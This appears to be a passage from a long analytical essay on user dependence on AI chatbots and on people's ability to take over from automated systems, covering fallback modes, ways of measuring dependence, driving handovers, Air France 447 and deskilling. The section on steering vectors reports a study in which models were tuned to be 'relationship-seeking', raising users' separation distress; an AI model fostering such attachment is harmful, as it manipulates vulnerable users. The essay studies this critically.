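These designs protect against different losses. An exported chat history helps someone who kept useful information in the conversation, such as a list of medicines. It does much less for someone attached to the character, because another model given the same file may not sound like the companion they knew. A plainer persona keeps the information but removes the warmth, which may be what the user depends on. Many users of GPT-4o objected strongly when OpenAI replaced it with a model they found colder.

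A chatbot equivalent of the verified simple controller is also hard to find. A smaller language model would be cheaper, but its possible outputs are still too many to list, and it may handle a crisis worse than a larger one. A set of fixed replies would come closer, since a clinician could read them all in advance. They could include a crisis number and an explanation of what has happened to the service and when it will be back. But a lonely person who receives the same six sentences every evening has effectively lost the companion. For now, a provider can have a fallback that it can verify or one that a dependent user would find adequate, but probably not one that is both.

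### A reduced mode with an end date

A company that earns money from dependent users has an interest in deciding that they still need its product. It could describe almost any product as a reduced service, keep charging for it, and cite the users' distress as proof that stopping would be cruel. Its argument would look stronger the more dependent it had made them. Supporters of fixed limits are right to raise this objection, which is a good reason to distrust continuity of service as a general excuse.

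Supporters of reduced service can reply that a reduced mode may have an end date. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard distinguished recovery functions that later return control from those that keep it until the flight ends. A basic version offered during an outage is like the first kind, because the full service should resume after the repair. A wind-down for a dependent user would be like the second, and the earlier version of the companion would not return even if the user did well for a week.

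Suppose someone talks to an AI companion for five hours a day and the provider cuts the allowance by a fifth each week. After 11 weeks the allowance is about 26 minutes a day. It would never reach zero, so the schedule needs a final date, which the provider should announce at the start. Someone without a financial interest, such as a clinician or a friend the user chose beforehand, should decide on any extension. The provider could also be barred from charging during the wind-down, which would remove most of its reason to prolong it.

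If the user still can't cope when the end date arrives, the reduced mode has only delayed the sudden stop it was supposed to prevent. The recoverability rule suggests starting the wind-down while the user still has friends and habits to fall back on, rather than waiting until the companion is all they have.

Some dependence shouldn't end at all. A blind person who uses an AI system to read their post won't need it less after 11 weeks. The old service should keep running for them until a working replacement is in place, rather than end on a schedule that assumes their need will fade.

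## Can exposure and dependence be measured well enough to set a threshold?

A system needs a trigger to change mode, whether it stops, warns, hands over control or drops to a reduced service. A robot arm has a good trigger because a laser scanner can measure how close a person is, but no instrument measures how much someone depends on a chatbot. The provider can count hours or visits, give users a questionnaire, run software over their conversations, or test what they can still do alone. A threshold on any of these measures works only if higher readings mean more harm and the readings separate the few users in trouble from the many who are fine.

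### Hours and visits

Existing rules are mostly based on hours of use. Some of the best evidence that hours matter comes from an MIT and OpenAI trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on chatbots and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. After the trial, safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should nudge heavy users to take breaks.

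The researchers did not control how long people talked, so loneliness may have led to the longer use. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) call the effects of longer use small, quoting regression coefficients between 0.03 and −0.06. Fang and colleagues report a larger coefficient, 0.10, for emotional dependence.

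The low range of use in the trial is a bigger problem for anyone setting a limit. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. China's reminder appears after 120 minutes of continuous use, and those in New York and California appear after 180. A regulator therefore can't use the trial to determine whether harm sets in at two hours, at three, or at no particular point.

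The same amount of use also went with different levels of dependence in different versions of the chatbot. People who used the more expressive voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with it, compared with 4.35 for people who typed, but they were less dependent for the same amount of time, at least at ordinary levels of use. A time limit would tend to affect the voice users first.

How often someone uses a chatbot may be a better guide to dependence than how long each session lasts. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. Their use had typically "increased a lot" over time, while the others' had increased a little. Neither session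 length nor time since first use clearly separated the two groups.

Counting visits would catch people whose short breaks could keep resetting a session timer. Using a rise in use as the trigger has the advantage of comparing people with their own past, but it would also flag people who use the system more because they have just started a thesis.

Milton and colleagues do not think their survey justifies changing the law yet, and they are right to be careful. They counted only large differences between the groups, so session length could still be modestly linked to dependence. Participants estimated their own use, and people who already consider themselves dependent may remember using the chatbot more often. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship, whereas the American three-hour laws cover companion chatbots.

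### Questionnaires and tests of skill

Psychologists usually measure dependence by asking people about it. Fang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 that covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. After the first week the average score was 1.45, so most participants reported very little dependence.

Milton and colleagues gave their participants items from several such scales. Even the people who called themselves dependent still scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest available, the same as everyone else's. When they described their dependence in their own words, many wrote about handing over schoolwork and decisions. One programmer had noticed their coding skills fading as they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it.

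The most likely explanation is that the scales measured craving and distress in people who mainly worried about losing an ability. A low score could then correctly indicate little emotional dependence while failing to detect lost skill. Some of the 74 may also have used the word "dependent" loosely. There is no agreed test for checking these explanations, and without one a provider can't know how many dependent users its own detector misses.

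Questionnaires would probably become less accurate if providers used them to trigger mode changes. A person who wants to keep their AI companion, and knows that a high score will restrict it, can choose "disagree".

The most direct way to measure lost skill is to have people do the task without the system and compare the result with an earlier one. People can't easily fake an ability they no longer have, but short tests are noisy. Suppose a doctor who reads 80% of scans correctly without software takes a test of 20 scans. The expected score is 16, but the doctor would score 14 or lower about one time in five without any loss of skill. Lowering the threshold from 14 to 12 would cut false alarms to about 3%, but it would also miss many doctors whose skill had started to decline. A longer test would be more accurate but would take the doctor away from patients for longer.

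### A curve that bends back

A provider could also monitor its own product and limit how strongly it encourages attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of increasing that encouragement. They trained a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers added to an AI model's internal activity to make it more relationship-seeking. The model then joked more, claimed feelings and showed more interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. The researchers made five versions of the model by multiplying the vector by values from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

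The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions of the AI, and each had a five- to ten-minute conversation with it every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between these two groups, so comparisons between the groups are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions of the AI.

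The main measure of attachment was separation distress, or how sad people felt when their conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, it was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People were starting to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also study in addiction.

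Attachment did not keep rising with warmth, however. The fitted curve has the form

attachment = *b*₀ + *b*₁λ + *b*₂λ² + *b*₃λ³,

where λ is the multiplier, *b*₁ is positive, and *b*₂ and *b*₃ are negative. As λ increases from zero, the positive term pushes attachment up at first, and then the negative terms outgrow it and pull attachment down. The peak was at about λ = 0.5. At full strength, the AI's displays of emotion seem to have put people off.

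Attachment is strongest at λ = 0.5, so a simple rule that more warmth is worse would not work. Suppose a regulator capped λ at 0.75. A company whose companion ran at 1 could comply by lowering it to 0.5, which would increase attachment. Only a cap below the peak would prevent this, and it would affect ordinary products, because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28. Setting the threshold on attachment itself would be safer, if a provider could measure it.

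The bend concerns the AI's behaviour, not hours of use, so it isn't evidence that people who chat for five hours are less attached than people who chat for one. The MIT and OpenAI results are weak evidence of the opposite.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell over the month. About 23% showed the worrying combination of wanting the AI more and liking it less, but two random trends would put about a quarter of people in each of the four groups. The difference between versions of the AI is more informative. One more person showed the combination for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

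Another possible sign of dependence is whether people keep using a system when nobody asks them to. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot users (14 of 65) said they had continued, compared with 62% of the game players (40 of 65).

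By that measure, word games are more habit-forming than an AI companion, yet few people want them restricted by law. Continued use can be a sign of enjoyment as easily as of harm. The participants were also given a companion they had not sought out, so the result reveals little about people who do seek one. Six of the 65 chatbot users were still chatting after four weeks. A threshold would be meant to protect people like these six, and an average over the other 59 is a poor guide to how they are doing.

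### Finding dependence in conversations

Software can check conversations directly for signs of attachment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a guide for distinguishing healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Using this guide to analyse ChatGPT traffic, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. It called this an initial estimate that might change materially, and it gave no error rates for the detection.

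Experts would not always agree on the cases either. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. It is arguably harder to judge from a few pages of chat whether a stranger is dependent.

Anthropic's researchers published more detail about their method in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, to study "disempowerment", their term for AI use that leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. A small model first removed conversations with negligible risk, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several measures, including attachment and reliance. Reliance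 counted as severe if the user could not function without the AI, as in "I can't get through my day without you".

Anthropic reports severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200. The more severe the reliance, the more often the conversation showed potential for disempowerment. Setting a threshold requires a steady relationship like this. But the same model rated both reliance and disempowerment potential from the same text, so some of the link may come from the rater.

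These rates are hard to compare with OpenAI's because they are shares of conversations, while OpenAI's are shares of users. Suppose 100,000 people have ten conversations each in a week. If 1 in 2,500 conversations involved severe reliance, there would be 400 of them. The share of users affected could be anywhere from 0.04%, if 40 people had all ten of their conversations in this group, to 0.4%, if 400 people had one each.

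The accuracy check was also lenient. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases, which matter most here.

User satisfaction cannot replace these ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A provider that assumed satisfied users were safe would miss many of the users at risk.

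*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looked for more specific behaviours. Five annotators marked 14 signs of emotional overreliance in 114 conversations from Character.AI and Replika. The paper found that current open models could detect 12 of the 14 satisfactorily in at least one set-up, but a provider would have to choose its set-up before knowing which one worked. The signs were fairly common but came and went within conversations, so the paper recommends acting on patterns that recur and build up rather than on isolated signals.

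That advice is sensible, but it requires a detector that tracks a person over time. OpenAI says that recognising risk that only becomes clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, and its work on this has focused on self-harm and harm to others.

### Why most flagged users would be false alarms

Suppose 0.15% of a million users are dependent, a figure borrowed from OpenAI's rate for heightened attachment. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of dependent users (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of the others (its specificity).

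| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 12% of the flagged users (1,350 of 11,335) are dependent, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than seven to one. OpenAI compares its own problem to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

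The same errors make it hard to measure how common dependence is. A provider that counted this detector's flags would estimate that 1.13% of users are dependent, more than seven times the true share.

In theory, waiting for a pattern to recur helps a lot. Suppose the provider acts only when the detector flags a user in two separate weeks. If the errors in those weeks are independent, the detector flags 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of dependent users both times, or 1,215 people, and wrongly flags only about 100 others. About 92% of the people the provider acts on are dependent.

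In practice the errors won't be independent. For example, a novelist who drafts love letters with a chatbot will look attached every week. If the detector flags a tenth of the wrongly flagged people a second time, the provider acts on about 1,000 users who are fine, and the share of users it acts on who are dependent drops to 55%. The provider also misses 285 dependent users instead of 150, and it acts at least a week later for those it does find.

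### How sure a provider should be before it acts

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the provider does next. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is dependent. If the provider acts, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is better when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

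The costs below are invented. A miss costs 100 in every row, and the actions get harsher.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Minimum *p* | Justified at 12%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a reminder | 1 | 1 ÷ 101 = 1% | Yes |
| Have a person review the case | 10 | 10 ÷ 110 = 9% | Yes |
| Lock the account | 50 | 50 ÷ 150 = 33% | No |

The 12% figure supports the argument for starting gently. At that level, a provider can justify a reminder, but it can justify a lock-out only after confirming the signs, for instance by waiting for them to recur.

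The rule can also make mild actions look more worthwhile than they are if it counts all the harm from a miss. It should count only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a reminder prevents just a fiftieth of the harm, a miss counts as 2 instead of 100, and the minimum *p* rises from 1% to 33%. A reminder that everyone dismisses prevents no harm, so it isn't worth showing to anyone, even if it causes very little inconvenience.

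Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error would be. A provider that counted only its own losses would set the threshold too high, because the harm from a missed case falls mostly on the user and their family. A regulator could ask for the figures behind a threshold and challenge them, which would be easier than arguing about whether a company cares enough.

### When dependence spreads

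Users also affect one another, which a threshold for individuals does not account for. The mathematician Weinan Wang, in *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, models reliance on AI as spreading through a population like an infection. In the model, people either rely mainly on other people for support, use AI casually, or depend on it. "Relational capital", a number from 0 to 1, represents how much good human support is available. AI use reduces it, and when it is low, people take up AI faster and take longer to stop depending on it.

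The model's "invasion number" is the number of new casual users that one casual user brings in, on average, when nearly everyone else still relies on people and human support is at its best:

*N* = β × [1 ÷ (κ + δ) + κ ÷ (κ + δ) × 1 ÷ γ].

Here β is the rate at which each AI user draws in others, κ is the rate at which casual users become dependent, δ is the rate at which they give AI up, and γ is the rate at which people leave dependence. The first part in the brackets is the average time a person spends as a casual user. The second is their chance of becoming dependent, multiplied by the average time they would stay so. With Wang's example values (β = 0.2465, κ = 1/3, δ = 0.15, γ = 0.5), this gives

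*N* = 0.2465 × (2.07 + 0.69 × 2) = 0.85.

Because each user brings in fewer than one other, a small group of AI users dies out. But the same values allow a second stable state, which Wang calls a trap, where 48% of people depend on AI, another 26% use it casually, and relational capital has fallen to 0.29. A large enough shock, such as the sudden launch of a very flattering companion or the collapse of local human support, can push the population into the trap, and it then stays there.

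In this example, the trap exists whenever the invasion number is above about 0.69. An authority that checked only whether the number was below 1 would judge 0.85 safe, though one bad year could leave half the population dependent. The trap is also harder to leave than to avoid, a form of hysteresis that no engineer designed. Reducing the number from 0.85 to 0.75 would not free a population already in the trap, because the number would have to fall below about 0.69.

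Contact between groups adds to the risk. When Wang linked 30 groups in two communities, with the same values inside each group, the invasion number rose from 0.85 to about 1.13, high enough that even a small amount of AI reliance could spread.

Wang has not fitted the model to data. The values are illustrative, so neither 0.69 nor 48% is an estimate for any real population. The trap also assumes that AI use erodes human support, which the trials disagree about. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users socialised less, but Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of a companion on social health, and Kirk and colleagues found none from relationship-seeking AI. Trials that last a month may be too short to detect a slow change, and they can't capture what happens when a person's friends all start using companions too. The most useful next measurement might be how quickly people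 stop being dependent with and without good human support, since the model is sensitive to both rates.

### Detecting dependence means monitoring people

The signals that seem most informative are also the most intrusive. A session timer can work without keeping any data after the session ends. Counting visits requires a log of when someone used the service. Detecting attachment that builds over months requires software that analyzes a person's conversations and links them to each other.

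Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to looking at conversations one at a time. Their tool grouped and summarised the conversations so that no researcher had to read a particular person's chats. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it suggests studying those patterns at the user level. This would probably improve detection, but it would also give the company a lasting record of how emotionally dependent each customer appears to be, which insurers, employers or divorce lawyers might want to obtain.

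The conversations are unusually private. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort in sharing personal information with the AI at 68 out of 100 on average, and relationship-seeking versions raised it further. If a provider with the detector in the table had staff review every flagged user, they would read the private conversations of more than seven users who weren't dependent for each one who was. Some users who learned of this would stop confiding in the chatbot or move to a service that didn't check. Dependent users who feared losing their companion would have more reason than most to move.

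A provider can reduce the intrusion by counting visits on the user's own phone and showing a reminder there, without sending the count anywhere. It could also ask for the user's consent before reading conversations for signs of dependence, perhaps when the user chooses a friend to contact. It could delete its records after a month, but then it could not notice that someone's use had doubled over a year.

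## Can people who rely on a system still take over from it?

To be fit to take over from an automated system, a person needs enough attention to see what is happening and enough skill to respond. Relying on the system can weaken both, but at very different speeds.

### The hardest moments and the least practice

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the operator's job then becomes mostly watching a machine that rarely fails and taking over when it does.

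People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for no more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time.

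Operators can also lose the skills they need to take over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because it happens when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

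She also objected to automatic systems that degrade gracefully. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it, so she wanted such systems to "fail obviously". Her warning also applies to reduced service, because when a backup starts silently, the user doesn't know that anything has changed. The system has to announce the mode change even when the user hardly notices a difference.

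### How long drivers need

In a typical takeover experiment, the person in the driver's seat watches a video or does some other task while the car or simulator drives itself, until it asks them to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

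Across 520 cases collected by an earlier review, studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In another 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues caution that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where much of the research takes place.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for a deadline because some drivers take much longer than average. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common distribution with a long tail of high values, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds (an invented figure). Half of drivers respond within 2.2 seconds, but about 1 in 26 has not responded after 7 seconds, a common allowance in experiments, and about 1 in 100 has not responded after 10.

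*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and faster when the request came with a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment, which suggests that even a little practice helps. In studies with longer average takeover times, the times also varied more.

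The evidence on urgency is less consistent. The 129-study analysis found faster takeovers in urgent situations, but a more recent *systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, found that takeovers took 37% longer when requests were urgent. Studies define urgency differently, which may explain the conflict.

Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily take over well. In the 51-study analysis, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Some of those drivers were probably fast because they had been given very little time, which may also have caused the crashes. Even so, a carmaker that judged its handovers by how quickly drivers touched the controls could end up favoring handovers that lead to worse driving.

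Drivers taking over from an automated system need longer to drive well than to touch the controls. In two simulator experiments, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers needed eight to ten seconds to settle into a steady speed and course, and that their heart rate and skin conductance took even longer to settle. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in the average 2.72 seconds before the driver's first input, and roughly another 290 to 360 metres while the driver settles. Adding figures from different experiments is crude, but it shows that the ten seconds a UN-approved car must allow before it starts to stop itself may cover the first input but little of the settling.

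Liang and colleagues propose giving each driver a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the suggested allowances left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond that. More time is not always better, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The prediction would have to account for the driver as well as the traffic. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main predictor of whether drivers took over without a collision, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A car has no easy way to measure working memory, though it can detect whether its driver is holding a phone.

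### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air-accident investigation agency BEA, describes a mode change that went wrong within a minute.

Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a reduced mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up sharply. The plane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed, and in less than a minute it was outside the range in which it could fly normally. A stall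 warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The co-pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings and said so, which suggests that inattention alone does not explain this failure. The readings were wrong for at most 61 seconds. But neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, knowing the warning was coming. The pilot flying may also have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which was no longer true in the mode it had just entered.

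The displays made things worse because no message clearly identified the disagreement between the speed readings. The stall warning also cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even if the plane was still stalling. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they were dealing with a "simple" loss of airspeed information.

The reduced mode kept the aircraft flyable, but it required more skill from the pilots than the normal mode did, at the moment when they least understood what was happening. Designers of a reduced mode have to consider how much skill it requires as well as how much of the service it preserves.

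In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, reversing their 2023 acquittal, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Both companies had blamed pilot error, and Airbus said it would appeal. The presiding judge faulted the lower court for overlooking the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. If that reasoning stands, a company may find it harder to escape responsibility by pointing out that a person was in control at the end.

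### Doctors who lose the software for a day

The pilots had never learned the skill they needed, but experts may also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

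*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

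The study was observational, so something other than the software may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but seasonal changes or differences in why patients were examined could still have contributed. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination did not change noticeably, though there were too few to rule out a decline.

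*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this Polish study. In June 2026, a Norwegian trial reported a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they used detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies.

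| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a detection | Any adenoma or cancer | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided rate before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Unaided rate after | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

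An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least in those clinics. A smaller fall is still possible, since an odds ratio of 0.76 would correspond to a drop of about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors appeared to improve, but not after the researchers accounted for differences between patients. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed.

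The software also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. In Poland it was on some days and off on others, so doctors may have carried habits from assisted days into unaided ones. The two studies are compatible if deskilling depends on how much people rely on a system, but neither measured reliance directly.

### Learners who never acquire the skill

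Bainbridge's worry about later generations is easier to test, because researchers can randomly decide who learns with help. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 mostly junior software developers write code using a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. They had finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, which is a concern for supervision because people have to find the faults in code that an AI system writes.

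Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the work tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it tended to score 65% or more. The researchers did not assign these styles, so more curious developers may have asked more questions and learned more. The quiz also covered only one new library and came straight after the task, so the trial did not test whether the gap lasts. The trial is still better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, but it concerns a different problem, because some of these developers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had. A test that compares people with their own past performance would therefore show no decline.

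### Supervising agents that write code

An AI agent can work for many minutes without a person, so supervising one resembles Bainbridge's control room more than it resembles programming. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work that the agent does in response to one instruction.)

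People may stop checking the agent as they grow comfortable with it. Anthropic favors another explanation, that they stop approving every small step and save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. Part of the rise in interruptions is automatic, though, because users who no longer approve each step can't refuse a bad one beforehand and have to interrupt the agent instead. Experienced users may also have differed from the start, since people who disliked the agent would have quit before their 750th session.

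Interviews suggest that people skip some checks deliberately and miss others by accident, and the same person might do both in different tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users described adjusting their checks to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, which is sensible. But they didn't notice some lapses at the time, and they could stay busy with an agent without thinking about what it produced.

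Neither approvals nor interruptions show whether people catch mistakes. Suppose a user supervises 1,000 turns, 50 of which contain a serious error, and interrupts 90 times. Those 90 interruptions could have stopped all 50 errors or none of them. To find out, an employer could count the errors that came to light later and check how many the user had let through. Planting errors would be quicker, but Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often causes operators to stop trusting it.

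*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) takes the pessimistic view that "oversight degrades the overseer." It recommends measuring the quality of oversight directly, and setting rules for what an agent may do without approval so that it asks only when a decision needs human judgement. Fewer requests would probably help people stay attentive, but would do little to maintain their skills, because a programmer who approves three important changes a day still isn't writing any code.

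### A possible point of no easy return

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that separates attention from skill. "State bandwidth" is a person's readiness to think for themselves at a given moment. It changes over minutes or hours, and a break from AI output can restore it. "Structural capacity" is the underlying competence, which people build through practice and lose over weeks to years without it. Restoring state bandwidth does not restore structural capacity, so a driver can be alert and willing to take over but still not know how to control a skid.

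The distinction casts some doubt on the usual interpretation of the Polish study. The doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, and it would be surprising if three months of part-time help had reduced their competence by a fifth. I think it is more likely that they looked less carefully on unaided days than that they lost ability, and a lapse in care should be quicker to reverse.

The theory's new claim is that people eventually cross a "surrender threshold". Their unaided performance holds up fairly well until that point, then drops sharply, and taking over becomes much harder. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but worry that an emergency leaves no time for relearning. At the extreme, they predict "preference inversion", in which someone prefers to delegate, can no longer do the task, and denies having lost anything.

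Nobody has tested the surrender threshold, but the paper that proposes it describes a study that could refute it. Researchers would follow people with and without AI help for a long time and regularly make them work alone. If unaided performance fell in a straight line as delegation built up, the theory would be wrong. Researchers would have to look at each person's results, because an average can hide sudden drops. If ten people each fell from 90% to 50% overnight, one of them each month, the group's average would fall by a steady four points a month.

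A designer would need to know whether skill declines steadily as people delegate more or drops sharply at some point. If it declines steadily, any limit on delegation trades convenience against skill, and a limit that is slightly too high does slightly more harm. If it drops sharply at a different point for each person, a single limit would come too late for some people. Until someone runs the study, the distinction between attention and competence is the more useful part of the theory, because a break reminder or a louder alarm can only help with attention.

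### Returning some of the work early

Mustapha Mouloua, who helped develop the theory, had worked on a possible remedy 30 years earlier. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people flew a simulator for three half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice any faults it missed. Everyone did this badly for the first 40 minutes.

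In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave one group the engine task back to do by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly got it back. After the automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than people who never got the task back.

The experiment supports returning work to people before anything goes wrong, and the second group's success suggests that a system could limit this to those who need it. But the experiment measured attention within a single sitting, so it cannot show that ten minutes of manual work would preserve a skill over a year.

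Aviation relies on longer-term practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. After Air France 447, the BEA called for regular exercises in manual handling and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and for training that takes pilots by surprise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in normal operations when conditions were suitable. Since 2019 its rules have also required airline pilots to train in a simulator for unreliable airspeed and full stalls, both of which the crew of Flight 447 faced.

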